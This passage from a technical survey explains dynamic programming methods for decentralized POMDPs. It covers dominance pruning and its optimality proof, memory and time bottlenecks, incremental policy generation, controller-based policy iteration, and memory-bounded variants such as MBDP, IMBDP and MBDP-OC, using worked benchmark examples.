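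Game theorists call a tree that fails this test *very weakly dominated*. Weak dominance also requires the replacement to be strictly better in at least one situation, and strict dominance requires it to be strictly better in all of them. Very weak dominance allows a tie in every situation, so the planner must remove trees one at a time and compare each with those still present. Otherwise, two trees with identical value vectors could each justify removing the other.

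### Why pruning alternates between agents

Removing one agent's tree can make another agent's tree removable. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that there is one state and each of two agents has two trees, with these shared rewards:

| | Agent 2 follows X | Agent 2 follows Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 follows A | 5 | 0 |
| Agent 1 follows B | 3 | 2 |

Agent 1 can't remove anything at first, because B is better than A if the probability of Y is above one half. Agent 2 can remove Y, since X is better against both A and B. Agent 1 then no longer has to consider beliefs that give any probability to Y, and since A is better against X, agent 1 can remove B.

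The planner prunes each agent's trees in turn until a full pass removes nothing. This is called iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Each removal also shortens the other agents' value vectors. In the channel example, pruning node 2's trees from eight to six shortens node 1's vectors from 32 entries to 24, and node 1's beliefs become distributions over 24 combinations.

The order in which agents take turns can affect which trees remain. For a team, the order can't lower the best achievable value, because every removal is safe, as proved below.

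Some unneeded trees may remain even when no agent can remove any more on its own. If the bottom row of the table changed so that B earned 0 with X and still earned 2 with Y, agent 1 would have to keep B in case agent 2 follows Y, and agent 2 would have to keep Y in case agent 1 follows B, although B and Y earn less than A and X. This is again the problem of person-by-person optimality. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues suggest testing several agents' trees together, which would let the planner remove B and Y simultaneously, but they leave the general condition to future work.

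The dependence between agents also makes the exhaustive backup hard to avoid. POMDP planners can rule out some plans before building them. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* notes that, for a team, it seems difficult to rule out one agent's plans before generating all the other agents' plans, because those plans are part of what the first agent is uncertain about.

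### Choosing the joint policy

Once the trees cover the whole horizon, the planner can use the start distribution. It computes Σ b₀(s) · V(s, q) for each remaining joint policy q and picks the policy with the highest value. On the two-step channel, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of trees to compare. If both buffers start full, two pairs tie for the best value, 2. In each, one node sends while the other waits, and then they swap; the pairs differ only in which node sends first.

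A single-agent POMDP planner can discard its trees at this point and keep only the value vectors, because the agent can track its belief while acting and choose its best action by looking one step ahead. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues had no way to do this for several agents, so the team's planner must keep the trees as well, although it can save some memory by storing shared subtrees only once.

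The planner uses the start distribution only at the end, so the same sets of trees can solve the problem for any start distribution. But it also keeps trees for situations that may never arise. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) points out that on many problems the team can reach only a small part of the belief space, and that a tree survives if it is useful against any of the other agents' current trees, even those that later prove useless.

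### Why an optimal joint policy survives

Pruning a short tree rules out every longer tree that contains it. On the channel, a four-step tree has four two-step subtrees, one for each pair of signals a node can receive in the first two steps. Removing two of the eight two-step trees cuts the number of possible four-step trees from 32,768 to 10,368 before the planner builds any of them. A team-optimal result is guaranteed only if these cuts always leave at least one optimal joint policy.

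In their proof, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues repair an optimal joint policy whenever pruning would remove a subtree it uses. They start with a team-optimal joint policy built from the remaining trees and consider the case where the planner is about to remove a tree q that agent i's policy uses as a subtree. By the second form of the dominance test, some mixture p of agent i's other trees does at least as well as q in every state and against every combination of the other agents' current trees.

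Agent i's policy can now be changed so that wherever it would have started to follow q, it draws a tree at random according to p and follows that one. For example, if node 1 was going to wait and then send only after "collision", it now follows "wait, then send" with probability 0.1 and "wait, then wait" with probability 0.9. Nothing changes before this point, so the earlier rewards stay the same, and so do the probabilities of reaching this point in each state with each combination of partner trees. The expected reward from then on is at least as high as before, so the modified joint policy is worth at least as much as the original.

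Agent i's policy is now random, but the planner stores only deterministic trees. The proof resolves this with a 1953 theorem by the game theorist Harold Kuhn. If an agent remembers everything it has done and observed, making random choices along the way is equivalent to choosing a complete deterministic tree at random before starting. Agent i could make all its possible random choices in advance and then follow the resulting tree.

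The value of the random policy is thus a weighted average of the values of several deterministic trees, none of which contains q. At least one of these trees must be worth at least as much as the average, and so at least as much as the original policy. Since the original policy was optimal, this tree gives an optimal joint policy that doesn't use q.

The planner can now remove q, and the same argument applies to the next removal, starting from the repaired joint policy. At least one team-optimal joint policy remains after the last round of pruning, so comparing all the remaining candidates at b₀ will find a team-optimal one. The argument works for any start distribution because the mixture matches q in every state.

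The proof guarantees the quality of the answer but does not limit how many trees survive. How much pruning reduces the work depends on how many trees are dominated in the given problem.

### Games with conflicting rewards

The same algorithm runs on games in which agents have different rewards, with each agent's dominance test using its own reward function. But removing one agent's very weakly dominated trees can then hurt other agents. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 from either of two trees, while agent 2 earns 10 if agent 1 follows the first and nothing if agent 1 follows the second. Agent 1's test shows a tie, so the planner may discard either tree. If it discards the first, agent 2 loses the chance to earn 10 and agent 1 gains nothing. This can't happen in a team, because the agents share a reward function and so any tie holds for all of them.

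Even pruning only under strict dominance, so that ties no longer count, could remove an equilibrium that rests on what game theorists call an *incredible threat*. Imagine a shop that threatens a price war if a rival opens next door. Fighting would be strictly worse for the shop than sharing the market, so a planner working backwards would discard the subtree for the price war. Yet if the rival stays away, the shop never has to fight, and the threat doesn't lower its payoff. Backward pruning would therefore remove a strategy that isn't strictly dominated in the full game, because one of its subtrees is.

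In 2004, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues left open whether a dynamic programming method could prune only weakly or strictly dominated strategies. A team planner doesn't need such a method, because it maximizes shared reward and threats between teammates serve no purpose.

### Large teams of interchangeable agents

The 2004 algorithm is still a starting point for new exact methods. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, adapt it to teams with many interchangeable agents. Their method requires that agents in the same group have the same actions and observations, and that swapping actions or observations between them does not change the transition, reward or observation functions.

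In such a team, an agent needs to know how many others follow each tree, but not which ones. In a group of 12 agents with two actions and two observations each, every agent has eight two-step trees before pruning. An ordinary value vector would need 8¹¹, or about 8.6 billion, entries for each state to cover every assignment of trees to the other 11 agents. Counting how many agents follow each tree reduces this to 31,824. The planner also needs to perform the backup and the dominance test only once per group. Karabulut and Braun prove that this gives the same result as the original algorithm on the full model.

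The running time becomes polynomial in the number of agents if the number of groups, the horizon, and the sets of actions and observations are fixed. On Dec-Tiger, the counting adds more overhead than it saves because there are only two agents. Counting also does little to limit growth with the horizon. With one more step, each of the 12 agents would have 128 trees before pruning, and even with counting, about 6 × 10¹⁵ entries would be needed per state.

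## Why does exact dynamic programming run out of memory and time?

The 2004 algorithm prunes most of its candidates, yet on benchmark problems it still fails after one to four steps. This is mainly because it can prune only after it has built all the new trees and computed a value for every combination of them. Its peak memory therefore depends on what the exhaustive backup produces, however few trees survive pruning.

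### What one backup costs

If an agent has kept |Q| trees, the next backup generates |A| · |Q|^|O| new ones, where |A| is its number of actions and |O| its number of observations. Because |O| is the exponent, even a small set of trees can become very large. In *Incremental Policy Generation for Finite-Horizon DEC-POMDPs*, Amato, Dibangoye and Zilberstein (2009) ran the 2004 algorithm on a box-pushing problem with 100 states, in which each agent has four actions and five observations. Eight two-step trees per agent remained after pruning. The next backup would generate 4 · 8⁵ = 131,072 trees per agent, compared with 4 · 8² = 256 if there were two observations.

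The planner then needs a value for each state and each combination of trees. With two agents, that makes |S| · |Q₁| · |Q₂| values, and one table can serve both agents because they share a reward function. In Dec-Tiger without pruning, each agent has 2,187 three-step trees, so the table holds 2 · 2,187², or about 9.6 million, values and takes up 77 megabytes at eight bytes per value. One more step raises the total to about 410 trillion values, or 3.3 petabytes. A third agent would make the three-step table 2,187 times as large.

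Filling the table also takes time. For box pushing at three steps, the table would have about 1.7 trillion entries, each a sum of up to 100 · 25 = 2,500 terms. A computer that handled a billion terms per second would need up to about 50 days to fill the table before it could start pruning trees.

Pruning also takes a lot of time and memory, because the linear programs grow with the table. To test one unpruned three-step Dec-Tiger tree, the planner has to search for a belief of 4,374 probabilities, one for each pair of state and partner tree, and compare the tree with 2,186 alternatives. It may have to test the same tree several times, because pruning alternates between the agents. At four steps without pruning, a single test would involve about 29 million probabilities and 14 million alternatives.

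Either memory or time can run out first, depending on the problem and the machine. In *Predictive Representations For Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Boularias (2010) finds that the algorithm spends most of its running time on dominance tests but runs out of memory several iterations before it runs out of time.

### Plans for situations that never arise

Even after pruning, the planner keeps some trees that are useful only at beliefs the team could never reach, because it doesn't use the start distribution until the end.

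In the broadcast channel problem, for example, suppose both buffers start full. At most one message can get through in the first step, so the buffers can't both be empty at the second step. The dominance test still covers beliefs in which both are empty, as well as every possible mixture of the partner's remaining trees, including some that no sensible partner would follow.

Surplus trees increase the time and memory the next backup needs, because it combines them with all the others. On the two-step channel, six trees per node survive pruning. If two steps are the whole horizon and both buffers start full, the best joint policies use only two of the six, "send, then wait" and "wait, then send". The next backup turns the six trees into 72, but it would turn those two into only eight. In a longer problem, the planner can't keep only those two, because the later steps may start from other states.

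### Why extra states hurt

Extra states don't increase the number of policies, but in dynamic programming they lengthen every value vector and add variables to every linear program. They can also make pruning less effective, because a policy tree can be discarded only if its replacement does at least as well in every state.

Consider the last step of Dec-Tiger, and suppose first that the tiger is always on the left. Opening the right door then beats listening whatever the partner does:

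| Partner's action | Listen | Open right |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | −2 | +9 |
| Open left | −101 | −100 |
| Open right | +9 | +20 |

With only one state, the planner can discard listening and keep two one-step trees. When the second state, in which the tiger is on the right, is included, the planner has to keep listening too, because if each side is equally likely and the partner listens, listening is worth −2 and opening either door is worth −46. The next backup therefore produces 3 · 3² = 27 trees instead of 3 · 2² = 12.

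Adding states does not always increase the number of policy trees that survive pruning. A state that duplicates another lengthens each tree's value vector but gives the planner no new reason to keep a tree. Although the box-pushing problem has 100 states, the planner discarded 120 of each agent's 128 two-step trees.

### The 2004 experiment

Bernstein and colleagues compared their algorithm with a brute-force version that built the same trees but never pruned them. They ran both on the five-state broadcast channel, using a machine with two gigabytes of memory. Brute force completed three steps before memory ran out, and dynamic programming completed four. After the fourth step, dynamic programming had about 1% as many trees as brute force would have.

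Brute force would have needed 32,768 four-step trees per node, so 1% is about 330. That large saving allowed only one extra step. Another backup would turn 330 trees into about 218,000 per node, and the table of values for all pairs and states would have about 240 billion entries. At eight bytes each, that is nearly two terabytes, roughly a thousand times the machine's memory. Modern computers have far more memory than two gigabytes, but this allows only a step or so more. When each agent has two observations, every backup roughly squares the number of trees, so the new table's size is about the fourth power of the previous number of trees.

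The test covered only one problem, on which a fixed timetable is optimal over four steps, so the 1% figure is weak evidence of how much pruning would achieve on other problems. Bernstein and colleagues identified the growing number of trees, and the memory they use, as a major bottleneck.

### Compressing beliefs about the partner

*Exact Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs with Lossless Policy Compression* (Boularias and Chaib-Draa, 2008) shortens the value vectors while keeping the solution exact, by replacing beliefs about the partner's whole policy trees with beliefs about sequences of actions and observations.

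An example in Boularias's thesis has four three-step trees for the partner. They prescribe the same actions for the first two steps and differ only in the last action, which depends on the final observation, x or y:

| Partner's tree | Last action after x | Last action after y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | a | c |
| 3 | b | a |
| 4 | b | c |

Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to follow tree 1 or tree 4. After x, the partner will then take a or b with equal probability, and after y, a or c. The agent would predict exactly the same if it thought trees 2 and 3 were equally likely. The two beliefs differ only in how the partner's action after x is linked to its action after y, and this link never matters because the partner will receive only one of the two observations. Each of the agent's own trees is therefore worth the same under both beliefs. It follows that, in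 every state,

V(against tree 4) = V(against tree 2) + V(against tree 3) − V(against tree 1)

The planner can calculate the fourth value from the other three, so it doesn't have to store it.

A *test* is an alternating sequence of actions and observations, and a tree contains the test if an agent following the tree would take those actions after those observations. The planner can build a matrix with a row for each tree and a column for each test, entering a 1 where the tree contains the test and a 0 elsewhere. Some columns are weighted sums of others, so the planner keeps only a linearly independent set, the *core tests*, and can calculate the probability of every other test from the core tests' probabilities. The example has eight tests but only three core tests.

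Boularias proves that the planner can get this saving without first building the whole matrix. After an exhaustive backup, extending the old core tests with every action and observation at the front always produces a set that contains sufficient new core tests. This set is at most |A| · |O| times as large as the old one, and standard elimination removes the redundant tests in polynomial time. In Dec-Tiger, the three one-step tests grow to at most 18 at two steps, 108 at three and 648 at four. A four-step belief about the partner therefore needs at most 648 numbers per state, compared with 14 million for a belief about unpruned trees.

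The compression is lossless because it merges beliefs only if each of the agent's trees has the same value under all of them. But it does not reduce the number of the agent's trees, so the planner still has to generate |A| · |Q|^|O| of them and test each one.

Boularias and Chaib-draa tried the method on two benchmarks and report that dynamic programming scaled better with compression, though they call the results preliminary. *Planning in Decentralized POMDPs with Predictive Policy Representations* tests a simpler version that splits each partner tree only at its first step and ignores any further redundancy. With ordinary trees, the planner reached horizon four on Dec-Tiger and on a problem where two agents try to meet on a 2 × 2 grid. With split trees, it reached horizon eight on both. The planner compared trees only at a few dozen to a hundred random beliefs, so it was not exact. At horizon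 four on Dec-Tiger, the split version returned a joint policy worth 4.39, while the version with ordinary trees found one worth 4.80. The loss came from the random beliefs and the loosened constraints on them, not from describing the partner by sequences.

Sequences also make it possible to avoid backups. Aras and Dutech (2014), in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, use a general-purpose optimizer to select the action-observation sequences that make up an optimal joint policy. A Dec-Tiger agent has 777 such sequences of up to four actions. Memory grows exponentially with the horizon instead of doubly exponentially, but running time can still be doubly exponential. The method outperforms dynamic programming on standard benchmarks, but on most problems it is slower than exact top-down heuristic search, which also returns a team-optimal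 joint policy.

### Building fewer trees

The other exact fix reduces the number of trees that the backup generates. The planner can't run the dominance test on one agent's new trees until the other agents' new trees exist. Amato and colleagues therefore test the old trees again before combining them, which is possible because the other agents' old trees already exist.

Their method, incremental policy generation, relies on the fact that an agent's action and observation can rule out some states, whatever the other agents did. If a robot with a reliable sensor sees a wall on its right, it must be in a place with a wall on its right. For each agent, the backup goes as follows:

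1. Choose a first action a and an observation o that might follow it.
2. Find every state that could result, allowing for any earlier state and any action by the other agents.
3. Run the dominance test on the agent's existing trees, but only over beliefs about those states and the other agents' existing trees. Keep the trees that pass as possible continuations after a and o.
4. Repeat for every observation, then build each tree that starts with a and continues with one of the permitted trees after each observation.
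5. Do the same for every other first action and pool the results.

The planner then prunes the new trees with the usual dominance test over all states.

For an agent with three existing trees and two observations, an exhaustive backup creates 3² = 9 new trees for each first action. Suppose that after one of these actions, the first observation leaves two possible states, and each of the three trees is useful for some belief about them. The second observation leaves only one possible state, for which the same tree is always best. The agent then needs only 3 · 1 = 3 new trees that start with this action.

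Amato and colleagues prove that this shortcut preserves an optimal joint policy. If step 3 rejects a tree after a and o, some mixture of the permitted trees can replace it in every state that could follow. The ordinary dominance test after the backup would therefore have pruned any longer tree that used the rejected tree after a and o.

A second version of the method also uses the start distribution. For the first few steps, the planner works out which states each agent's possible histories could lead to and ignores the rest. The result is still team-optimal, but only for that start distribution. Amato and colleagues used this information only for roughly the first half of the horizon in their experiments, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps from the start.

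Each method had two gigabytes of memory and two hours to run. The table shows how many trees each agent had after the final round of pruning, with both numbers given where the agents differ.

| Problem | Horizon | 2004 algorithm | Incremental generation | With known start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid (81 states, 9 observations) | 3 | Failed | 5 (16 s) | 5 (17 s) |
| | 4 | Failed | 40 (42 s) | 10 (53 s) |
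| | 5 | Failed | Failed | 148 and 145 (600 s) |
| Box pushing (100 states, 5 observations) | 2 | 8 (14 s) | 8 (2 s) | 2 and 3 (1 s) |
| | 3 | Failed | 256 (1,159 s) | 5 and 6 (6 s) |
| | 4 | Failed | Failed | 233 (1,138 s) |
| Mars rovers (256 states, 8 observations) | 2 | Failed | Failed | 12 and 15 (83 s) |
| | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The savings come mainly from trees the planner never builds. At horizon three on the grid, an exhaustive backup would turn each agent's five trees into 5 · 5⁹, or nearly 10 million, while incremental generation built five. In box pushing, knowing the start reduced the surviving three-step trees from 256 per agent to five for one agent and six for the other, which suggests that most of the 256 were useful only in situations the team would never face.

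The number of trees eventually grows too large for this method as well. Without start information, the planner generated 25,960 five-step trees on the grid and then failed while pruning them. It had used only 43 minutes of its two hours, so it probably ran out of memory. The method also depends on observations that rule out states. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that listens can hear either sound whichever side the tiger is on, so listening rules out nothing. Opening a door does help, because the agent then knows that the problem has reset and that both sides are equally likely.

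An exact top-down search that merges equivalent histories did better on the rover problem, solving horizon four in 103 seconds. On the grid and box-pushing problems it stopped at horizon three, one or two steps short of incremental generation with a known start. The two methods ran on different computers, but the difference in horizons suggests that they use different kinds of structure. Amato and colleagues propose combining their backup, which reduces the number of trees, with the compression of Boularias and Chaib-Draa, which shortens the trees' value vectors.

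### When there is no last step

Over an infinite horizon, dynamic programming has no last step to start from, so *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* starts from any finite-state controllers, one per agent, and repeatedly improves them. Each controller consists of nodes. The current node determines the agent's action, and the next observation determines which node follows. Both choices can be random.

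A tree's value depends on shorter trees, down to single actions. A controller can return to a node it has already visited, so the planner has to find all the values together by solving a system of linear equations. For a joint node q, with one node for each agent, and discount factor γ, the equation is

V(s, q) = Σₐ P(a | q) · [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′, o | s, a) · P(q′ | q, a, o) · V(s′, q′) ]

The second sum runs over next states s′, joint observations o and next joint nodes q′. The system has one equation for each pair of state and joint node, so it has as many unknowns as the table of tree values would have entries.

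Each round starts with an exhaustive backup, which adds a node for every choice of action and every assignment of existing nodes to observations, making |A| · |Q|^|O| new nodes per agent. The planner then simplifies or improves the controllers without lowering their value. It can remove a dominated node, as it would a dominated tree, and redirect its incoming transitions to the mixture of nodes that replaces it. It can also adjust the probabilities at an existing node, using a linear program to look for an improvement that holds in every state and against every combination of the other agents' nodes.

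Adjusting nodes keeps the controllers small but can get stuck at a joint controller that no such adjustment improves. The exhaustive backups guarantee convergence. After k of them, the controllers include every possible way for the team to act over the first k steps, followed by the original controllers. Because of discounting, what happens after those k steps matters less as k grows. In Dec-Tiger with γ = 0.9, 73 backups are enough to guarantee that the best available joint policy has a value within 1 of the optimum.

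The algorithm can therefore get within any chosen ε of the optimum in finite time, but it reaches the optimum only in the limit, because an optimal policy may need infinitely many nodes. In practice, the controllers grow so quickly that the algorithm will usually run out of resources before it gets close to the optimum, even if the planner removes nodes to slow the growth. If each Dec-Tiger agent starts with a single node and the planner removes nothing, each controller grows to 4, 52, 8,164 and then about 200 million nodes in four backups.

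The controllers can save memory by sharing a source of random numbers, which the paper calls a *correlation device*. In its example, two agents face a problem with two states that they can't tell apart. The team receives a reward of R if both agents choose A in the first state or both choose B in the second, and −R otherwise. Agents without memory that randomize independently can guarantee no more than −R/2 per step on average. If they use a shared coin flip to choose either A together or B together, they average zero. The flips contain no information about the state or what either agent has seen, and the agents could generate them all before they start. Larger controllers could achieve the same value without the device, so it only reduces how much memory the agents need.

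Incremental generation also works for controllers, since a backup combines nodes in the same way as it combines trees. In *Incremental Policy Generation for DEC-POMDPs*, Amato and Zilberstein (2009) write that the original policy iteration algorithm cannot find high-quality solutions within the available time and memory. Their version uses the problem's structure to limit the search, and it scales better while keeping the optimality guarantee.

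## What is lost when dynamic programming keeps only a few plans?

Exact pruning keeps every policy tree that might be useful in some situation, and there are soon too many of them. MBDP, the algorithm in *Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2007), keeps only k trees per agent at every step, with k fixed in advance. It always returns a complete joint policy, but not necessarily a team-optimal one, because this pruning is lossy.

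### How MBDP chooses its trees

MBDP uses top-down heuristics to estimate which situations the team will be in when a tree starts. These heuristics quickly produce a plausible joint policy for the early steps, but they provide no guarantees, unlike the admissible heuristics used in exact search. One heuristic plans as if the hidden state were revealed after every step, which reduces the problem to an MDP, and another picks actions at random.

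For two agents, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give each agent a one-step tree for each action.
2. Pick a heuristic and follow its policy from the start distribution to the step where the current trees would begin. This produces a likely joint belief, meaning the distribution over hidden states that the agents would hold if they pooled their observations.
3. Compute the value of every pair of trees at that belief. Keep the best pair and take both trees out of the running.
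4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each agent has k trees.
5. Run an exhaustive backup on those k trees.
6. Go back to step 2. When the trees are h steps long, return the best pair for the start distribution.

MBDP does not need linear programs because it compares trees at one belief at a time. It can also run again using the joint policy it found as the heuristic, on the assumption that a good policy leads to the beliefs that matter.

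The work per step no longer depends on how many steps came before. In Dec-Tiger with k = 3, each backup produces 3 · 3² = 27 trees per agent, or 729 pairs, regardless of how long the trees are. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of backups and so roughly doubles the running time.

Memory grows linearly too, because a new tree consists of one action and, for each observation, a pointer to an existing tree. On the box-pushing problem with k = 3 and a horizon of 100, an agent stores at most 300 nodes. A single policy tree for that horizon would have about 2 × 10⁶⁹ nodes if written out in full.

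The number of observations is still an exponent, however. Each backup creates |A| · k^|O| trees per agent, which for box pushing, with four actions and five observations, gives these totals:

| k | Trees per agent after a backup | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 972 | 944,784 |
| 5 | 12,500 | about 156 million |
| 10 | 400,000 | 160 billion |

MBDP made it possible to plan over long horizons, but only with very small values of k on any problem with more than a few observations.

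### How the best joint policy gets lost

The most obvious risk is that MBDP discards a subtree that the team needs. In Dec-Tiger with a horizon of two and k = 2, for example, the heuristics might propose two beliefs for the last step, one with the tiger certainly on the left and one with it certainly on the right. The best pairs for these beliefs are "both open right" and "both open left", so MBDP keeps no subtree that listens at the last step. The best remaining plan is to listen once and then open the door opposite the sound, which is worth about −14.2, whereas listening twice is worth −4.

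A larger k or a better choice of beliefs would fix that case. The deeper problem is that no agent can compute a joint belief while acting. For each belief it considers, MBDP picks the pair of trees that would be best if both agents knew they were at that belief. During execution, each agent selects its tree using only its own history, so the two may follow trees from different pairs. The planner accounts for such mismatches when it evaluates longer trees, but only after it has selected which subtrees to keep.

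A small example shows that better sampling of joint beliefs can't always help. Two states are equally likely. Each agent independently learns the state with probability one half and otherwise learns nothing, and then each chooses A, B or Z:

| Choices | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 10 | 0 |
| Both B | 0 | 10 |
| One A, one B | −100 | −100 |
| At least one Z | 4 | 4 |

At any joint belief, one state has a probability of at least one half, so either "both A" or "both B" is worth at least 5. Any pair with a Z in it is worth 4, so it is never the best. Yet in the team-optimal joint policy, an agent chooses Z if it knows the state is 2, and A otherwise. This policy earns 10 in state 1 and an average of 3 in state 2, or 6.5 overall. Without Z, a mismatch is too risky, so the agents must ignore what they learn and always make the same choice, which is worth 5.

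A planner that kept only the best pair at each joint belief would never keep Z, however many beliefs it tried. MBDP removes each tree it chooses from the candidates, so with k = 3 it would keep Z after choosing the better trees. This offers less reassurance when a backup produces 972 candidates and MBDP keeps only three.

For single-agent POMDPs, sampling beliefs densely enough can bring the error below any chosen ε. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* explains that this argument doesn't carry over to teams because each member's best decision also depends on its partners' policies, which a bottom-up planner has not fixed when it chooses its trees. The paper gives no bound on the loss from this choice, but suggests trying to compute one for each problem as the algorithm runs.

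Lossy pruning can guarantee a bound on the error if the planner has no fixed limit on memory. *Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Carlin and Zilberstein) presents an algorithm that returns a solution within a chosen error bound whenever it solves the problem. The algorithm relaxes the exact dominance test, keeping a tree only if it beats the trees already kept by more than ε at some multi-agent belief. The total error is at most ε times the number of pruning rounds. With a horizon of 10 and two rounds per step, ε = 0.05 guarantees an error of at most 1. The number of surviving trees still depends on the problem, so the planner can run out of memory, as the exact one can.

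### Early results on the broadcast channel

When MBDP appeared, other planners could not plan beyond a horizon of about 10 steps on the standard benchmarks. MBDP reached 100,000 steps on the broadcast channel within 24 hours. It matched the known optimum of 3.89 at four steps and scored 4.79 at five, compared with 4.70 for point-based dynamic programming, an earlier method that also compares trees at selected beliefs but has no memory limit.

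It's hard to conclude much about lost value from this benchmark. After the fourth step, MBDP's value rises by 0.90 for each extra step, up to 90.29 at horizon 100. Node 1 earns the same 0.90 per step by always sending while node 2 stays silent, because node 1's buffer refills with probability 0.9. A planner needs only a few trees to represent this schedule.

### Considering fewer observations

IMBDP, the improved version of MBDP, reduces the exponent by running the backup over only the few most likely observations for each agent. Many observations are very unlikely at a given point. A robot that has just turned away from a door, for instance, will rarely see the door at the next step. IMBDP then fills in the missing branches by local search, trying the available subtrees for each branch and keeping whichever works best. On box pushing with k = 3, considering three of the five observations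 cuts the backup from 972 trees per agent to 108.

The paper bounds the error from these partial backups by

h² · (1 − p) · (R_max − R_min)

where p is the lowest probability, over all histories and joint actions, that the next joint observation is among those considered. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. No two joint policies can differ by more than h · (R_max − R_min) anyway, so the bound is informative only if h · (1 − p) is below 1. For 100 steps, the chosen observations would have to cover more than 99% of the probability in every situation. The paper itself calls the bound mainly theoretical. It also leaves out the loss from keeping only k trees.

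Carlin and Zilberstein (2008), in *Value-Based Observation Compression for DEC-POMDPs*, object that an unlikely observation may still be important. Their method, MBDP-OC, merges observations based on how much value would be lost. For each pair of observations, it finds the single subtree that would serve best after both, then sums the probability-weighted value lost compared with choosing a subtree for each observation separately. This calculation assumes the worst case for the partner's action and subtree. MBDP-OC then merges the pair with the smallest loss and repeats until few enough groups remain.

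For a single agent, merging observations loses nothing at the chosen belief as long as there are at least k groups. With three subtrees and five observations, even the best tree must reuse subtrees, so some observations can share a branch without any loss. With a partner, the best subtree after an observation also depends on what the partner does, so merging observations can reduce the plan's value. Carlin and Zilberstein bound this loss only relative to MBDP with a full backup, which may itself be far from the optimum.

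A comparison of the two methods, both with k = 3, used a harder version of box pushing in which the agents restart from a random position after each success.

| Horizon | IMBDP, 2 observations | IMBDP, 3 observations | MBDP-OC, 2 groups | MBDP-OC, 3 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51.6 | 79.1 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 90.9 | 88.6 | 103.9 |
| 20 | 55.2 | 96.0 | 127.2 | 149.8 |
| 50 | 47.8 | 80.8 | 221.7 | 278.7 |
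| 100 | 38.2 | 72.8 | 350.4 | 503.8 |

Run times were almost the same, at about 30 seconds per step with two observations or groups and 460 to 470 seconds with three. At the slower rate, a 100-step plan takes about 13 hours.

IMBDP's values fall as the horizon grows, which can't be true of the optimum here. Each step of standing still lowers the team's score by only 0.2, so IMBDP's 20-step plan followed by 80 idle steps would have scored 80.0, more than the 72.8 it found for 100 steps. MBDP-OC's result shows that the optimum is at least 503.8, so IMBDP lost at least 85% of the achievable value. MBDP-OC's loss is unknown because nobody had an optimal value to compare its result with.

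The gap was much smaller, 13.0 against 11.6 at horizon 100, on a 3 × 3 meeting problem that Carlin and Zilberstein chose because it should suit IMBDP. The IMBDP paper had earlier reported 2,112 for 100 steps of box pushing, but it used the version that restarts from a fixed position, and it describes those figures as preliminary and unsuitable for comparison.

### Searching the backup instead of listing it

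Other successors keep all the observations but avoid building every tree. Point-based incremental pruning (PBIP), which Amato and colleagues called the leading method of this family in 2009, uses branch and bound to build one joint policy tree for each selected belief. It fills in the tree piece by piece, computes upper and lower bounds on the unfinished tree's possible value, and abandons it if it can't beat an alternative. One valid upper bound comes from letting the agents choose the best pair of subtrees separately for each joint observation, as if they could share what they saw.

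PBIP considers every kept subtree after every observation, even those that are useless in the states that could follow. Amato and colleagues therefore added their incremental policy generation to PBIP, which rules out these useless subtrees beforehand, and reported significant performance gains. In the worst case, the search can still be exponential in the number of observations.

Kumar and Zilberstein (2010), in *Point-Based Backup for Decentralized POMDPs*, showed that even a single backup at a single belief is NP-hard. Their constraint-based backup treats the choice of subtrees as a constraint problem. It has one variable for each agent and observation, whose value is the subtree the agent follows after that observation. In box pushing with k = 3, each joint action gives 10 variables with three possible values, or 59,049 combinations, so the 16 joint actions give the same 944,784 pairs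 as before. But each payoff term involves only two variables, one per agent, and solvers for weighted constraint problems can use this structure to find the best combination without listing them all. Kumar and Zilberstein report speedups of up to two orders of magnitude over the previous best exact backup.

*Point-Based Policy Generation for Decentralized POMDPs* (Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, 2010) makes the backup itself approximate. It builds a joint policy directly for each belief and joint action, alternately improving each agent's choice of subtrees while the other's stays fixed. With the partner fixed, an agent can choose the best subtree for each observation separately, so in box pushing it evaluates 5 · 3 = 15 options instead of 3⁵ = 243 combinations. This makes much larger values of k practical, but the alternation can stop at a suboptimal pair of choices that neither agent can improve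 alone.

*Point Based Value Iteration with Optimal Belief Compression for Dec-POMDPs* (2013) solves the same one-step team problem with an integer program. Dropping the requirement that the variables be whole numbers gives an ordinary linear program, whose solution is very often whole-numbered anyway. In those cases, the linear program gives the exact answer with little computation.

Kumar and Zilberstein also give a polynomial-time approximation that guarantees a joint policy worth at least 1/k of the best one the backup could have produced. Such a factor can arise with two agents when the joint action is fixed and no continuation has a negative value. Suppose agent 1 follows the best joint policy, while agent 2 gets a random one of its k subtrees after each observation. For any joint observation, agent 2 has a 1-in-k chance of getting the subtree that the best joint policy would use. The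 pair therefore achieves at least 1/k of the best value on average, and some assignment of subtrees to agent 2 must do at least as well as that average.

This guarantee is weak, since it permits a loss of two thirds for k = 3 and nine tenths for k = 10. Negative rewards make it weaker still, because the planner has to shift them upwards before a ratio makes sense. For example, after both Dec-Tiger agents have listened once and have one step left, their best option is to listen again, for a reward of −2. Adding 101 to every reward turns that into 99. For k = 3, the guarantee is therefore 33, or −68 on the original scale.

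The factor also applies to only one backup at one belief, so losses can compound over the horizon. It is relative to the best result possible with the kept subtrees. In the example with A, B and Z, a planner that had kept only A and B would get 5 instead of 6.5, even with a perfect backup.

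## How does top-down heuristic search work, and when is it optimal?

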